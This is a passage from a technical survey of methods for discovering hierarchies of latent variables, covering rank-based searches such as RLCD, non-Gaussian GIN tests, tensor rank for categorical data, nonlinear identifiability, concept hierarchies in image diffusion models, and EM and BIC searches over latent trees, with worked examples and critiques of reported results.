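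| Type of graph | 2022 algorithm | Chow–Liu grouping | FindOneFactorClusters | GIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General hierarchy | 86% | 0% | 29% | 44% |
| Tree | 100% | 13% | 87% | 50% |
| Measurement model | 100% | 0% | 100% | 70% |

With 2,000 samples, the 2022 algorithm scored 70% on general hierarchies and 89% on trees. All three competing methods were tested on graphs outside the class they were designed for. GIN also relies on non-Gaussian noise, and its scores rose to 52%, 95% and 100% when the noise was uniform.

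Chow–Liu grouping's 13% on trees is surprising because the method is proven to recover trees. The authors attribute the low score to a strict measure that counts a whole group as wrong if one variable is misplaced. But the method also did worse on a more lenient measure. On trees, 9% of the entries in its table of edges were wrong, compared with 1% for the 2022 algorithm.

The large coefficients may also have hurt Chow–Liu grouping, although this is an inference from the settings, not an experimental result. With the average coefficient size, 2.75, and the average noise variance, 3, an edge from the top variable has a correlation of 0.94, and an edge one level down has a correlation of 0.99. Both are above 0.9, the limit at which the method's usual clean-up step removes latent variables. At average noise levels, about 65% of the edges from the top variable and 95% of those one level down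 exceed this limit. If the comparison included the clean-up step, it would have deleted many real latent variables.

Sampling error is a less likely cause. An edge with correlation 0.99 is only about 0.008 long, but with 10,000 samples the typical error in the distance between two siblings with such edges is much smaller, about 0.0003.

Strong edges make the rank tests easier, as halving the loadings in the four-variable example showed. The 86% may therefore be too high for data with weak loadings.

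### RLCD: observed variables as causes

The 2022 algorithm assumes that observed variables do not affect other variables. This rules out, for example, a survey in which one recorded behaviour leads to another or a recorded event changes an unrecorded attitude. In 2023, Dong and colleagues removed this restriction with Rank-based Latent Causal Discovery (RLCD).

RLCD allows an atomic cover to contain observed variables. If t of its k members are observed, the cover needs only k + 1 − t pure children and the same number of other neighbours. This is because an observed member can appear in both the rows and the columns of the matrix, where it takes the place of one variable on each side. In one example, the cover consists of X2 and a latent variable L2, which affect X4, X5 and X6. The matrix with rows X4, X5 and X2 and columns X1, X2, X3, X6, X7 and X8 has rank 2, so X2 and one unobserved variable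 account for the dependence.

RLCD has three phases:

1. Connect all observed variables, then remove an edge whenever two variables are independent given some others. Sets of three or more variables that all remain connected to one another may have a latent parent.
2. Within each overlapping group of such sets, search for covers from the smallest size upwards. Before accepting a group, check whether a collider could have caused its low rank.
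3. Remove doubtful covers and repeat the search around them.

The guarantee requires every latent variable to belong to an atomic cover and none to belong to a triangle of three mutually adjacent variables. A broad variable therefore cannot directly affect both a narrower variable and that variable's child. When two covers share effects, the number of shared effects plus the number of variables needed to separate the covers must be at least the covers' combined size. An extra check can replace this last condition, but it requires searching many more subsets.

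Under these conditions, RLCD recovers the Markov equivalence class up to the same two simplifying operations. With unlimited data, its output matches that of the PC algorithm if there are no latent variables, and that of the 2022 algorithm if no edges join observed variables.

Dong and colleagues tested both algorithms on graphs with an average of 15 observed and four latent variables. They scored the recovered edges by F1, ignoring direction.

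| Type of graph | RLCD, 2,000 samples | 2022 algorithm, 2,000 samples | RLCD, 10,000 samples | 2022 algorithm, 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-like | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| Measurement model | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.53 |
| General | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.45 |

The 2022 algorithm's scores hardly improved with more data because the test graphs included edges between observed variables, which the algorithm cannot represent. The table shows the benefit of allowing such edges, but it does not show that RLCD is better at finding purely latent hierarchies.

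The tests were favourable in other ways. They used only three random seeds and drew coefficients between −10 and 10, so most edges were very strong. Each method used the significance level that gave it the best results, which researchers cannot identify when the true graph is unknown. Dong and colleagues also applied RLCD to a personality questionnaire, which a later section covers.

### Search cost

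For m observed variables, r levels and a largest cover of size l, the 2022 paper gives an upper bound on the search time proportional to

r · Σₖ₌₂ˡ⁺¹ C(m, k)

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k variables from m. With 16 variables and covers of up to two, this is 680 groups per level. With 100 variables and covers of up to four, it is about 79 million. The corresponding bound for RLCD is higher, because each test also has to choose which observed variables to put on both sides. For 16 variables and covers of up to two, it is 4,280 per level.

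Both bounds appear to leave out one loop. Before testing groups, the algorithms choose which existing covers to replace with their children. With c active covers, there are 2ᶜ possible choices. This makes little difference with four covers but could dominate the running time with 30.

The searches are still far faster than trying every graph. Dong and colleagues estimate that enumerating all graphs would take 10⁶⁶ seconds for one of their typical test problems. Their full set of experiments took about three hours with RLCD and one hour with the 2022 algorithm.

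### Errors between levels

Each level of the search depends on the one below, so if the algorithm puts X12 in the wrong group, X12 becomes a stand-in for the wrong latent variables in every later test. The results of rank tests on a finite sample can also contradict one another. RLCD's code therefore checks for cycles before it accepts a new group.

In the 2022 simulations, accuracy was lower at higher levels of the hierarchy. On general hierarchies with 10,000 samples, the algorithm found 86% of the groups of observed variables but only 73% of all groups, including groups of latent variables. On trees, the figures were 100% and 89%. Since the algorithm found every group of observed variables on the trees, its errors there must have started at higher levels.

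Small samples reduce accuracy more. Ng and colleagues tested the 2022 algorithm on models in which each observed variable has one latent parent. Its F1 score was 0.50 with 100 samples, 0.85 with 300 and 0.93 with 1,000. It was still 0.93 with 10,000, so sampling error cannot explain the remaining mistakes. One possible cause is a fixed significance level, which makes the tests reject true constraints at the same rate however large the sample.

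Dong, Ng and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern for RLCD in *Score-based Greedy Search for Structure Identification of Partially Observed Causal Models*. On graphs with about 15 observed and five latent variables, its F1 score rose from 0.33 with 100 samples to 0.76 with 1,000. They blame the number of tests and errors carrying over from one test to the next, and propose comparing whole graphs by likelihood instead.

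### When pure children are missing

The need for pure children is the hardest condition to meet in practice, but one shared variable is not a problem. Suppose *program* has two latent parents, a space topic and a computing topic, and each topic also has words of its own. Each topic can then be a cover, and so can the pair, because the theorem allows one cover to lie inside another.

The theorem does not allow covers that partially overlap. If computing also shared a word with sport, the pairs {space, computing} and {computing, sport} could both be covers. They would share the computing words, but neither would contain or descend from the other. A vocabulary with many ambiguous words would often break this condition, and the proof does not establish what the algorithm would then return.

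The survey *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) still lists graphical restrictions as a requirement for finding hierarchies from ranks. Some restriction is unavoidable because, as with trees, one could otherwise add latent variables at will. The model that Dong, Ng and colleagues use allows almost any links between groups of latent variables, but requires 2k observed pure children for each group of k. It therefore excludes hierarchies in which some latent variables have only latent children.

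Other recent work replaces pure children with more informative data or different assumptions:

- *Beyond identifiability* (2026) uses data from several environments. It places no restrictions on the links among the latent variables and gives guarantees for finite samples.
- *Causal Discovery for Linear DAGs with Dependent Latent Variables via Higher-order Cumulants* (2025) uses features of non-Gaussian data beyond the covariances. A latent variable may have a single observed child if it also has a latent one.
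- Lee and Gu (2025), in *On Theoretical Identifiability of Discrete Latent Causal Graphical Models*, weaken the condition for yes-or-no latent variables.

*Latent Variable Causal Discovery under Selection Bias* (2025) extends rank constraints to data where a unit's chance of entering the sample depends on the variables themselves. It shows that these constraints identify models with one latent parent per observed variable. The result does not yet cover general hierarchies.

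The theorems for the 2022 algorithm and RLCD hold only in the limit of unlimited data and do not give a sample size. Yu and Honorio (2026), in *Provable Guarantees and Efficient Learning of Structural Equation Models with Latent Confounders*, prove a finite-sample result for a simpler task. They recover the directed edges among p observed variables in the presence of r latent ones, which may affect the observed variables but not the reverse. If there are s edges to find, the number of samples must be at least on the order of

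max( s · log p, r · p )

The method splits the inverse covariance matrix into two parts. One has few nonzero entries and describes the edges between observed variables, while the other has rank at most r and captures the combined influence of the latent variables. The second part takes roughly r · p numbers to specify, so the required sample size grows in proportion to p, whereas for trees it can grow in proportion to log p. Because the method estimates only the combined influence of the latent variables, it does not recover how they connect to one another.

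## Hierarchies with discrete, non-Gaussian or nonlinear variables

The rank tests for linear hierarchies use only covariances, which can miss dependence when relations are nonlinear. Suppose a latent variable h is distributed symmetrically around zero and has two children, one equal to h plus noise and the other equal to h² plus noise. The children depend on each other, but their covariance is zero. Unordered categories, such as species, have no covariance until someone codes them as numbers. Even when a linear model is correct, covariances do not determine the direction of many edges.

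Methods for these cases still group variables and place latent variables above the groups, but they test something other than covariance rank.

### Linear models with non-Gaussian noise

In 2020 Feng Xie and colleagues proposed the generalised independent noise (GIN) condition. It concerns two sets of observed variables, Y and Z. The condition holds if there are weights w, not all zero, for which

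wᵀ Σ(Y,Z) = 0 and wᵀY is independent of Z

The first part of the condition requires nonzero weights w that make the weighted sum wᵀY uncorrelated with Z. This is a rank constraint, because such weights exist only if the rank of the cross-covariance matrix of Y and Z is lower than the number of variables in Y. The second part requires wᵀY to be independent of Z. This adds nothing for Gaussian variables, since uncorrelated sums of them are already independent, but it is a stronger requirement for other variables.

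This extra strength can reveal the direction of an edge. In the original four-variable example, suppose the arrow runs from h1 to h2, so that h2 = 0.5 h1 + e, and let n₁ to n₄ be the noise in the observed variables. Take Y = {1, 3}, with either 2 or 4 as Z:

- For Z = {2}, the weighted sum is x₃ − 0.5625 x₁ = 0.9 e + n₃ − 0.5625 n₁. Variable 2 is 0.7 h1 + n₂, which has no term in common with this sum, so the two are independent.
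- For Z = {4}, the weighted sum is x₁ − 0.444 x₃ = 0.6 h1 − 0.4 e + n₁ − 0.444 n₃. Variable 4 is 0.3 h1 + 0.6 e + n₄. Their covariance is 0.6 × 0.3 − 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.75 = 0, but both contain h1 and e.

By the Darmois–Skitovich theorem, two weighted sums of independent variables can be independent only if every variable that appears in both is Gaussian. GIN therefore holds for variable 2 but fails for variable 4, unless h1 and e are both Gaussian. If the arrow ran from h2 to h1, the results would be reversed, although the covariances could be the same.

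Finding the direction takes more data than grouping the variables. If h1, e and all the noise terms have uniform distributions, the square of the second weighted sum correlates at only about −0.06 with the square of variable 4. With 1,000 samples, the typical error of such a correlation is about 0.03. At that sample size, the tetrad test easily rejects a wrong pairing of the same variables.

GIN can also find siblings. The weighted sum 0.7 x₁ − 0.8 x₂ contains only noise, so it is independent of variables 3 and 4. When there are several latent parents, Y needs more variables. According to the review of earlier work in *Identification of Nonlinear Latent Hierarchical Models* (Kong, Huang and colleagues, 2023), the 2020 method allows every pair of observed variables to have several latent parents.

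Xie and colleagues extended the approach to hierarchies in 2022. As in the rank-based search, observed descendants stand in for latent variables. Suppose a broad variable L has two latent children, each with an observed descendant. Each of these observed variables is a multiple of L plus noise from its own branch, so a suitable weighted difference of the two removes L and is independent of everything outside the two branches. The method needs linear relations, non-Gaussian noise and enough neighbours for each latent variable. Kong and colleagues describe it as the only earlier method that handles triangles of mutually adjacent variables, a case RLCD's guarantee excludes.

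### Tensor rank for categorical data

*Learning Discrete Latent Variable Structures with Tensor Rank Conditions* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2024) uses the rank of the joint probability table to help find the structure of models with categorical variables. The table is a tensor, and its rank is the smallest number of rank-one terms that add up to it. Decomposing the table into these terms also gives the model's parameters once its structure is known.

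The three-valued variables from the spectral example can show how. Each has probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 in one hidden state and 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 in the other. Let variables 1 and 2 hang from h1, let 3 and 4 hang from h2, and let h1 and h2 each have two equally likely states and agree in 75% of cases. The joint table of variables 1 and 3 is:

| | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value 1 | 0.205 | 0.08 | 0.115 |
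| Value 2 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Value 3 | 0.115 | 0.08 | 0.205 |

The top and bottom rows add up to four times the middle row, so the rank is 2. The table for the siblings 1 and 2 also has rank 2. A pair of variables is therefore enough to determine the number of hidden states, but not whether the two share a parent.

The joint distribution of four observed variables can show whether they all depend on a single two-state hidden variable. If they did, their joint probability table would be a sum of two rank-one terms, one per state, so its rank would be at most 2. Here the four variables are independent only given both h1 and h2, which together have four combinations of states, so the rank is at most 4. It is exactly 4, because arranging the 81 probabilities in a 9 × 9 matrix, with the values of variables 1 and 3 as rows and those of 2 and 4 as columns, gives a matrix of rank 4, and a tensor's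 rank is never lower than that of such a matrix.

Chen and colleagues prove the general rule. Take every set of variables, observed or latent, that makes the chosen observed variables independent of one another. The rank equals the number of joint states of the smallest such set, measured by states. Their algorithm uses the rule as follows, for latent variables that all have r states:

1. Find r from the rank of the table for any two observed variables.
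2. Accept three variables as siblings if their joint table with any fourth variable has rank r.
3. Merge overlapping groups and place a latent variable above each.
4. To test whether two latent variables are independent given p others, take one child of each of the two and two children of each of the others. The latent variables are independent if the joint table has rank rᵖ.

The second step resembles the search in FindOneFactorClusters but uses tensor rank instead of tetrads. The links among the latent variables can form any acyclic structure, which the fourth step identifies up to Markov equivalence. Each latent variable needs three pure observed children. Every observed variable must also have more states than any latent variable, which excludes binary data such as the newsgroup words.

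In simulations, the latent variables had three states and the observed variables had four. The table shows the share of latent variables that each method missed, averaged over ten datasets, when four latent variables formed a loop and each had three observed children. Bayesian pyramids are layered models with binary latent variables.

| Samples | Tensor rank | Bayesian pyramids | Recursive grouping | BuildPureClusters |
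|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 25% | 30% | 55% | 86% |
| 10,000 | 17% | 25% | 50% | 83% |
| 50,000 | 8% | 20% | 50% | 83% |

None of the three competing methods suits these data. BuildPureClusters assumes linear relations, and recursive grouping cannot represent a loop. Recursive grouping did much better on a chain of three latent variables, where it missed 10% with 50,000 samples and tensor rank missed 6%. Even there it may have been at a disadvantage, because the determinant distance fails when observed variables have more states than hidden ones.

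The method's weak point is the rank test. There is no reliable way to find the rank of a noisy tensor, so Chen and colleagues fit r terms from several random starting points and apply a chi-square test to the best fit. Their formula for the degrees of freedom does not depend on r, although a fit with more terms has more free parameters. For four variables with four values each and r = 3, the table has 255 free entries and the model has 38 parameters, which leaves 217 degrees of freedom.

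They report recovering the expected structure from two surveys. One had only 204 respondents, and the method found four hidden states. Under the theory's assumptions, each answer must then have at least five possible values, so a table of four answers has at least 625 cells. Most of those cells are empty, which makes a chi-square test unreliable.

The theorems cover a single layer of latent variables with observed children. An appendix sketches an extension to hierarchies, again using observed descendants as stand-ins for latent variables, but leaves the algorithm and proof to future work.

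### Counting mixture components

In 2021 Bohdan Kivva and colleagues proposed a method for learning models with discrete latent variables. It places few limits on the observed variables, which may be continuous and depend nonlinearly on their parents. The method assumes a "mixture oracle", a procedure that correctly returns the number of components in the distribution of any set of observed variables.

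Suppose x₁ depends on a latent variable with two states, x₂ depends on another with three states, and x₃ depends on both. If every combination of states gives a different distribution, x₁ has two components, x₂ has three and x₃ has six. Together, x₁ and x₃ still have only six. The logarithms of these counts show what two variables share:

- x₁ and x₃: log 2 + log 6 − log 6 = log 2, so they share a latent variable with two states.
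- x₁ and x₂: log 2 + log 3 − log 6 = 0, so they share none.

The sizes of the components then give the joint distribution of the latent variables, from which standard methods can find the links among them. Kong and colleagues note that these links can take any acyclic form because the latent variables are discrete. But each latent variable needs observed children, so the method does not cover hierarchies with purely latent levels.

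In practice, the analyst has to replace the oracle with a clustering method, which can miscount the mixture components. For example, an even mixture of two normal distributions with the same spread has only one peak if their means are within two standard deviations of each other.

### Shared information in nonlinear models

Kong and colleagues replace rank with the information that two groups of variables share. Their basic model has two observed vectors:

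v₁ = g₁(z, s₁) and v₂ = g₂(z, s₂)

Here z is the shared part, s₁ affects only v₁, and s₂ affects only v₂. The functions can be nonlinear and s₂ may depend on z. Suppose a fitted model has this form and reproduces the joint distribution of v₁ and v₂ exactly. Its estimate of z is then an invertible function of the true z, under three main conditions:

- A smooth function can recover z, s₁ and s₂ from v₁ and v₂ together.
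- The derivatives of the functions vary enough from one point to another. This excludes linear models, whose derivatives are constant.
- Every component of z affects both v₁ and v₂.

In a hierarchy, v₁ is one observed variable and v₂ is all the others, so the shared part consists of the latent parents of v₁.

The first condition is demanding because, in a hierarchy, it requires every latent variable and every noise term to be a function of the observed data. The four-variable example fails it because there are six independent sources of variation (h1, e and four noise terms) but only four observed numbers. The nonlinear theorem therefore does not contain the earlier linear results as special cases. It suits data in which each observed variable is a long vector, such as an image, and the noise has few dimensions.

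If z is a single number identified only up to an invertible transformation, the estimate could be z³ or −z, which carry the same information but may differ from z in units, spacing or sign. If z is a vector, its components can also mix. For example, a latent variable that consists of size and brightness could be estimated as their sum and difference. The result identifies the information the latent variable carries about the data, but not which of its components are meaningful.

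The conditions on the graph are milder than for atomic covers. Each latent variable needs two pure children, which may be latent, and no directed path may join two siblings. Several paths may join two latent variables, and the theorem identifies the direction of every edge. The algorithm starts with all observed variables active and repeats these steps:

1. For each active variable, fit the basic model with that variable as v₁ and the other active variables as v₂.
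2. Merge estimates that predict each other, because they represent the same parent.
3. If one estimate predicts several others but they cannot predict it, treat it as a combination of several parents and split it.
4. Replace children with their parent in the active set, but only once all the parent's children are active.

The fourth step matters when a latent variable z₄ has two latent parents, z₂ and z₃, and all three have observed children. The first round finds all three latent variables but replaces only the children of z₄. The second round uses z₄ as v₁ and finds z₂ and z₃ as its parents.

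Kong and colleagues first tested the basic model on simulated data in which v₁ depends on the positive values of z and v₂ on the negative ones. Their estimates explained 83% to 93% of the variation in z. An earlier approach explained 67%, but it assumes that v₁ and v₂ each determine z on their own, and they designed the simulation to violate that assumption.

They then tested a hierarchy in which one observed variable had two latent parents and the other four had one each. In theory, estimates from variables with the same single parent should predict each other perfectly. In the test, these estimates explained 83–86% of each other's variation, while estimates from variables with different single parents explained 53–57%. The estimate from the variable with two parents explained 86–90% of the variation in the others, which explained only 52–55% of its variation. The pattern is as expected,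 but the algorithm needs a cutoff for what counts as a perfect prediction.

To test the method on images, they cropped each handwritten digit in two ways and rotated each crop twice, giving four views in a known tree. Estimates from two views of the same crop explained 65–78% of each other's variation, compared with 42–53% for views of different crops. The method also grouped questions from a personality test by the trait each was meant to measure, but it left some questions out. The theorem does not cover this result because answers on a five-point scale cannot determine a continuous latent variable.

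Kong and colleagues describe the algorithm mainly as a way to prove identifiability. They warn that, because it is a discrete search, it may not suit large datasets such as ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. In each round it must fit a separate neural network for every active variable, then run more fits to check for directed paths.

### Using time to allow noise

Measurements taken over time can remove the need to recover every noise term. *Towards Identifiability of Hierarchical Temporal Causal Representation Learning* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2025) studies a stack of L latent layers that change over time. Each layer depends on its own previous state and on the layer above, and only the bottom layer affects the observations directly. Weather data, for example, might have daily, monthly and seasonal layers.

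A single noisy observation of the bottom layer cannot determine the layers above it. But given the state of all layers at one moment, the past, present and future observations are independent of one another. Chang's method for trees also requires three conditionally independent groups. The proof follows the same idea but replaces the matrices with operators, which turn one probability distribution into another, and uses their eigenvalue decomposition to identify the latent state.

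The proof uses 2L + 1 observations, made up of the present one, L before it and L after it, or seven for three layers. Its key assumption is that the operators are injective, meaning that two different distributions over the current latent state always lead to different distributions over the next L observations. Li and colleagues consider this assumption easy to meet and give stock prices as an example. But it could hold only barely for a layer that changes slowly. For example, the next three days of weather add little information about the season beyond what the present day gives, so errors in the estimated distributions could greatly distort the recovered layer.

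This first theorem recovers all layers as a single block. A second separates the layers, using the fact that a layer's previous state has no direct effect on the layer below at the next step. The individual variables can also be separated under further conditions.

The paper trains a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to encode and reconstruct data. Its encoder receives past, present and future observations, as the proof suggests. The paper tests recovery on simulated series, and the quality and controllability of generated series on 11 benchmarks. The theorems apply only if the network matches the true distribution exactly, and good generated series are not evidence that its layers match the real ones.

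### Concepts inside image generators

*Beyond the Black Box* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2025) uses captions to help separate individual concepts in images. The arrows in its hierarchy run from parts to wholes, so wheels, a frame and handlebars in the right arrangement produce the concept "bicycle". Images of bicycles are selected for having that arrangement, and this selection makes the parts depend on one another. In the usual hierarchy, where the whole causes the parts, representing this dependence would require many extra edges between the parts.

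The theorem identifies each concept up to an invertible transformation of that concept alone. It uses the text to identify the broadest visual concepts, then uses each level to identify the one below. Like the 2023 theorem, it requires the image to contain all the information about the latent variables and the noise.

To separate the concepts, the theorem assumes a form of causal minimality, a preference for the simplest causal model that explains the data. For each part, there must be some set of wholes that have only that part in common. If every concept that includes handlebars also includes wheels, handlebars fail this condition. In a tree with several parts per whole, every part fails it, because each part belongs to only one whole, which also contains other parts. The theorem therefore needs overlapping concepts and does not cover ordinary latent trees. The learned graph must also give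 each concept no more parts than it really has, but the true number is unknown in practice.

The main experiments use Stable Diffusion 1.4, which turns random noise into an image in many small steps. Kong and colleagues treat the noisy early steps as the upper levels of the hierarchy and the later steps as the lower ones. At each of three steps, they train a sparse autoencoder, which describes the network's internal activity using at most ten of 5,120 learned features. They record which features are active for 10,000 captions and use the PC algorithm to connect features across steps. In one resulting graph, a feature for a cat's whole face links to features for its central face, eyes and mouth.

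To check the levels, they measured how much of the image the strongest feature affects at each step. They also removed that feature and compared the new image with the original, using a similarity score with a maximum of 1.

| Step | Share of image affected | Similarity after removal |
|---|---|---|
| 899 (most noise) | 53% | 0.948 |
| 500 | 30% | 0.995 |
| 100 (least noise) | 27% | 0.999 |

Changes at earlier steps have broader effects, as the hierarchy predicts. But they also have more later steps to spread through, so this pattern would be likely even without a hierarchy of concepts.

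The features also give control over the output. Suppressing a feature for nudity reduced the share of images flagged by a detector from 17.8% to 0.25% on one set of prompts, and from 98.7% to 0.66% on a set designed to provoke such images. Scores for how well ordinary images matched their captions did not fall. The paper calls its results the best on all benchmarks, but on another set, several competing methods scored lower than its 2.11%.

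The theorem does not cover the trained networks, because it requires a graph with few edges, whereas a sparse autoencoder limits how many features are active at once. Kong and colleagues call this limit an approximation of the theorem's condition. Raising the limit from ten active features to 100 made the graph dense and hard to interpret, and lowering it to four left out too much to explain the cat's face. The researchers acknowledge that nobody may be able to check the assumptions about the real concepts directly.

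*Learning by Analogy* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2025) has the same first two authors and also studies captioned images, but its arrows run from wholes to parts. It assumes that the concepts at one level are independent given the level above, which *Beyond the Black Box* criticises as unrealistic. Its theorem also identifies every concept separately, but requires that, for n concepts at one level, at least 2n + 1 different settings of the level above change their distributions in sufficiently different ways. Each result holds only for the type of hierarchy it assumes, and neither can be used to tell which type produced the images.

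The paper applies its theory to new combinations of familiar concepts, such as a peacock eating rice. A model that has seen peacocks and has seen chickens eating rice could produce this image if it has learned how a beak interacts with rice. The paper's model, HierDiff, is a modified Stable Diffusion 1.5. It moves from a general description to detailed ones as the noise decreases, and a penalty discourages different details from affecting the same part of the image. The paper calls this penalty a practical surrogate for a sparse latent graph, so the theorem does not cover this network either.

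HierDiff scored 79.3 on a benchmark of 1,065 complex prompts, compared with 63.2 for Stable Diffusion 1.5. Most of the gain seems to come from changes other than its two theory-based components, because HierDiff also uses a different text encoder and was trained on new data. The table shows scores for four of the benchmark's categories, with the two components removed in turn.

| Version | Global | Entity | Relation | Other |
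|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 74.6 | 74.2 | 73.5 | 67.8 |
| HierDiff without either component | 85.2 | 85.0 | 86.3 | 85.6 |
| HierDiff without the overlap penalty | 83.1 | 86.4 | 87.1 | 85.6 |
| Full HierDiff | 85.8 | 85.2 | 86.8 | 87.8 |

Together, the two components add 0.2 to 2.2 points in these categories. The first three gains are smaller than the variation between training runs, which is about 0.5 to 2.3 points depending on the category.

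## Searching over structures by likelihood

The methods described so far build a structure from many small tests, so one wrong result can cause errors in every later step. A search over structures instead scores each structure as a whole. It starts with one structure, finds the parameters that make the data most probable, and computes a score. It then changes the structure slightly and keeps the change if the score improves.

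### Expectation-maximisation on a tree

Parameters would be easy to fit if the data included the hidden variables, since one could count how often each state of a variable occurs with each state of its neighbour. Expectation-maximisation (EM) replaces the missing counts with estimates. It starts from a guess at the parameters and alternates two steps:

1. In the E-step, it uses the current parameters to calculate the probability of each hidden state for every sample.
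2. In the M-step, it treats these probabilities as fractional counts and chooses the parameters that fit them best.

In the earlier example of three words and a hidden topic, a posting with exactly one of the words has a 0.23 probability of being on the topic. It therefore counts as 0.23 of a posting on the topic and 0.77 of a posting off it. The new estimate of the topic's share is the average of the on-topic fractions over all postings.

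On a larger tree, a method that Pearl described in 1986 computes the probabilities by passing messages along the edges. The message from a variable u to its neighbour v gives, for each state s of v, the probability of all the data on u's side of the edge:

message(s) = Σₜ p(u = t | v = s) × (product of the messages that reach u from its other neighbours)

Suppose a posting contains two words that are children of h2, and each appears with probability 0.6 if h2 is on and 0.1 if it is off. The product of their messages to h2 is 0.36 for "on" and 0.01 for "off". If h2 is on with probability 0.8 when h1 is on and 0.1 when h1 is off, h2's message to h1 is 0.8 × 0.36 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.29 for "on" and 0.1 × 0.36 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.045 for "off". The two words multiply the odds that h1 is on by about 6.4. One pass from the leaves to the root and another back down give the probabilities for every edge,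 which are all the M-step requires.

### When EM finds the right parameters

EM never lowers the likelihood, but it can stop at a point that does not maximize it. *EM's Convergence in Gaussian Latent Tree Models* (Dagan, Daskalakis and Kandiros, 2022) proves that, for a star with positive correlations and unlimited data, EM converges to the true edge correlations from any starting values strictly between 0 and 1.

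For example, variables 1, 2 and 3 have correlations of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.45 with h1. If EM starts from 0.5 for all three, the E-step estimates h1 as (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)/3, with a remaining variance of 0.5. The average product of x₁ and h1 is then (1 + 0.56 + 0.36)/3 = 0.64. The average square of h1 is 0.608 from the estimate plus the remaining 0.5, or 1.108. The new correlation for variable 1 is 0.64/√1.108 = 0.61, and the other two become 0.59 and 0.53. After four rounds the values are 0.73, 0.70 and 0.49. (One of the paper's two versions of the update formula omits the remaining variance, which would give 0.82 for variable 1 after one round.)

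EM has a few incorrect fixed points. At one, all the edge correlations are zero. At the others, the hidden variable is a copy of an observed one, as with correlations of 1, 0.56 and 0.36 in this example. The proof shows that EM moves away from these points unless it starts exactly at one. With finite data, the number of samples needed for an error of ε grows as 1/ε² times a power of the number of tips, provided the correlations are bounded away from 0 and 1.

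For trees with several hidden variables, Dagan and colleagues prove a weaker result. If EM stops at a point where every edge correlation is strictly between 0 and 1, those correlations are the true ones. They do not prove that EM avoids points where some edge correlation is 0 or 1. Both results assume unlimited data generated by the tree being fitted, so they do not cover Zwiernik and Smith's table, which no tree could produce and for which EM found two different solutions.

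Small samples can also give the likelihood several peaks. *Likelihood landscape of binary latent model on a tree* (2025) gives an example with four yes-or-no tips and two samples where the likelihood has two peaks. Larger samples help if the edges are strong. Clancy, Lyu and Roch (2025), in *Sample Complexity of Branch-length Estimation by Maximum Likelihood*, study a simpler method that maximises the likelihood over one edge at a time. For balanced binary trees whose edges are well above the threshold for inferring ancestors, and a sample size that grows as a power of the tree's size, the likelihood has a single peak within a region around the true parameters, and this region does not shrink as the tree grows. The method quickly reaches the best fit if it starts inside that region.

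*Likelihood-Based Root State Reconstruction on a Tree* (2025) helps explain why this works. With unlimited data, the slope of the likelihood along one edge's parameter is nearly zero only at the true value, so a single round can give accurate estimates. Neither result guarantees success from an arbitrary starting point.

### Scoring a structure

Likelihood alone cannot choose between structures, because an extra hidden variable never makes the best fit worse. Most searches therefore use the Bayesian information criterion:

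BIC = log-likelihood − (κ/2) · log n

where κ is the number of free parameters and n the number of samples. In a tree of yes-or-no variables, each hidden variable adds one edge and so two parameters. With the 16,242 newsgroup postings that Choi and colleagues used, it must raise the log-likelihood by at least 9.7 to be worth adding.

In the four-variable Gaussian example, the true tree has one more parameter than a star. With 1,000 samples, BIC penalizes that parameter by 3.5, while the true tree's log-likelihood is on average about 111 higher than the best star's. BIC therefore easily selects the true tree if the search considers it.

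It is harder to find good candidate trees in large problems. Finding the maximum-likelihood tree is NP-hard, so practical methods search greedily and may stop at a tree that no single change improves, even if a better tree exists.

### Greedy searches for trees

Zhang's search for hierarchical latent class models starts from a simple model and tries changes of four kinds:

- add a hidden variable between an existing one and two of its neighbours
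- remove a hidden variable and attach its neighbours to another
- give a hidden variable one more state or one fewer
- move a branch from one hidden variable to another

Adding a hidden variable above 1 and 2 turns a star over the four example variables into the correct tree in one move. But with a star over 30 words, there are 435 possible pairs for that move alone, and evaluating each candidate requires fitting parameters. Choi and colleagues tried a 2008 version of the search on 100 newsgroup words, and it had not finished after several days. They also point out that the search is not guaranteed to find the right tree, even with unlimited data.

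Harmeling and Williams published a faster method in 2010 that builds the tree from the leaves up. It repeatedly joins two variables under a new hidden one, chooses how many states the hidden variable has, and never reconsiders a join. Each hidden variable must have exactly three neighbours, so the models tend to be large. When Choi and colleagues ran the method on 100 words from newsgroup postings, it produced 98 hidden variables from the full set of postings and 78 from half of them.

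Hierarchical latent tree analysis, the algorithm behind the newsgroup model at the start, splits the problem into layers:

1. Start a group with two closely related words and add related words one at a time.
2. After each addition, compare the best model with one hidden variable to the best model with two. If the second wins on BIC by more than a set margin, close the group and start another with the remaining words.
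3. Put a hidden variable above each group and connect these variables with the Chow–Liu method.
4. Give every posting its most probable value for each hidden variable, and use these values as the data for the next layer.

This makes large vocabularies manageable because each comparison involves only a few words. But the fourth step discards uncertainty, so a posting with a 0.23 probability of being on a topic enters the next layer marked as off that topic.

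In a regularised version of Chow–Liu grouping, Choi and colleagues use BIC to score the small latent tree around each interior variable of the spanning tree. They insert the tree with the best score and repeat until no insertion improves the score. They fill in the hidden variables already in the tree with random draws given the data, so they can score the next insertion without refitting everything.

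The number of candidates is at most the number of interior variables, far fewer than in Zhang's search. But the search can end too early because it stops when no single insertion helps. On the newsgroup words, the regularised version stopped at 26 hidden variables, while ordinary Chow–Liu grouping added 51 and reached a better BIC.

### Why BIC can mislead

BIC approximates the marginal likelihood, which averages the likelihood over all parameter values. With n samples, the data usually confine each parameter to a range of width about 1/√n. Each parameter therefore multiplies the average by roughly 1/√n, which subtracts ½ log n from the log of the average. But if a hidden variable is redundant, many parameter values fit equally well, and the average falls more slowly as n grows.

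*Marginal likelihood and model selection for Gaussian latent tree and forest models* (Drton, Lin and colleagues, 2014) calculates the correct penalty. For example, a star fits three independent observed variables perfectly whenever any two of its three edges are zero, whatever the strength of the third. The perfect fits therefore form three lines that cross where all edges are zero. The likelihood is called singular there because it lacks the usual single rounded peak.

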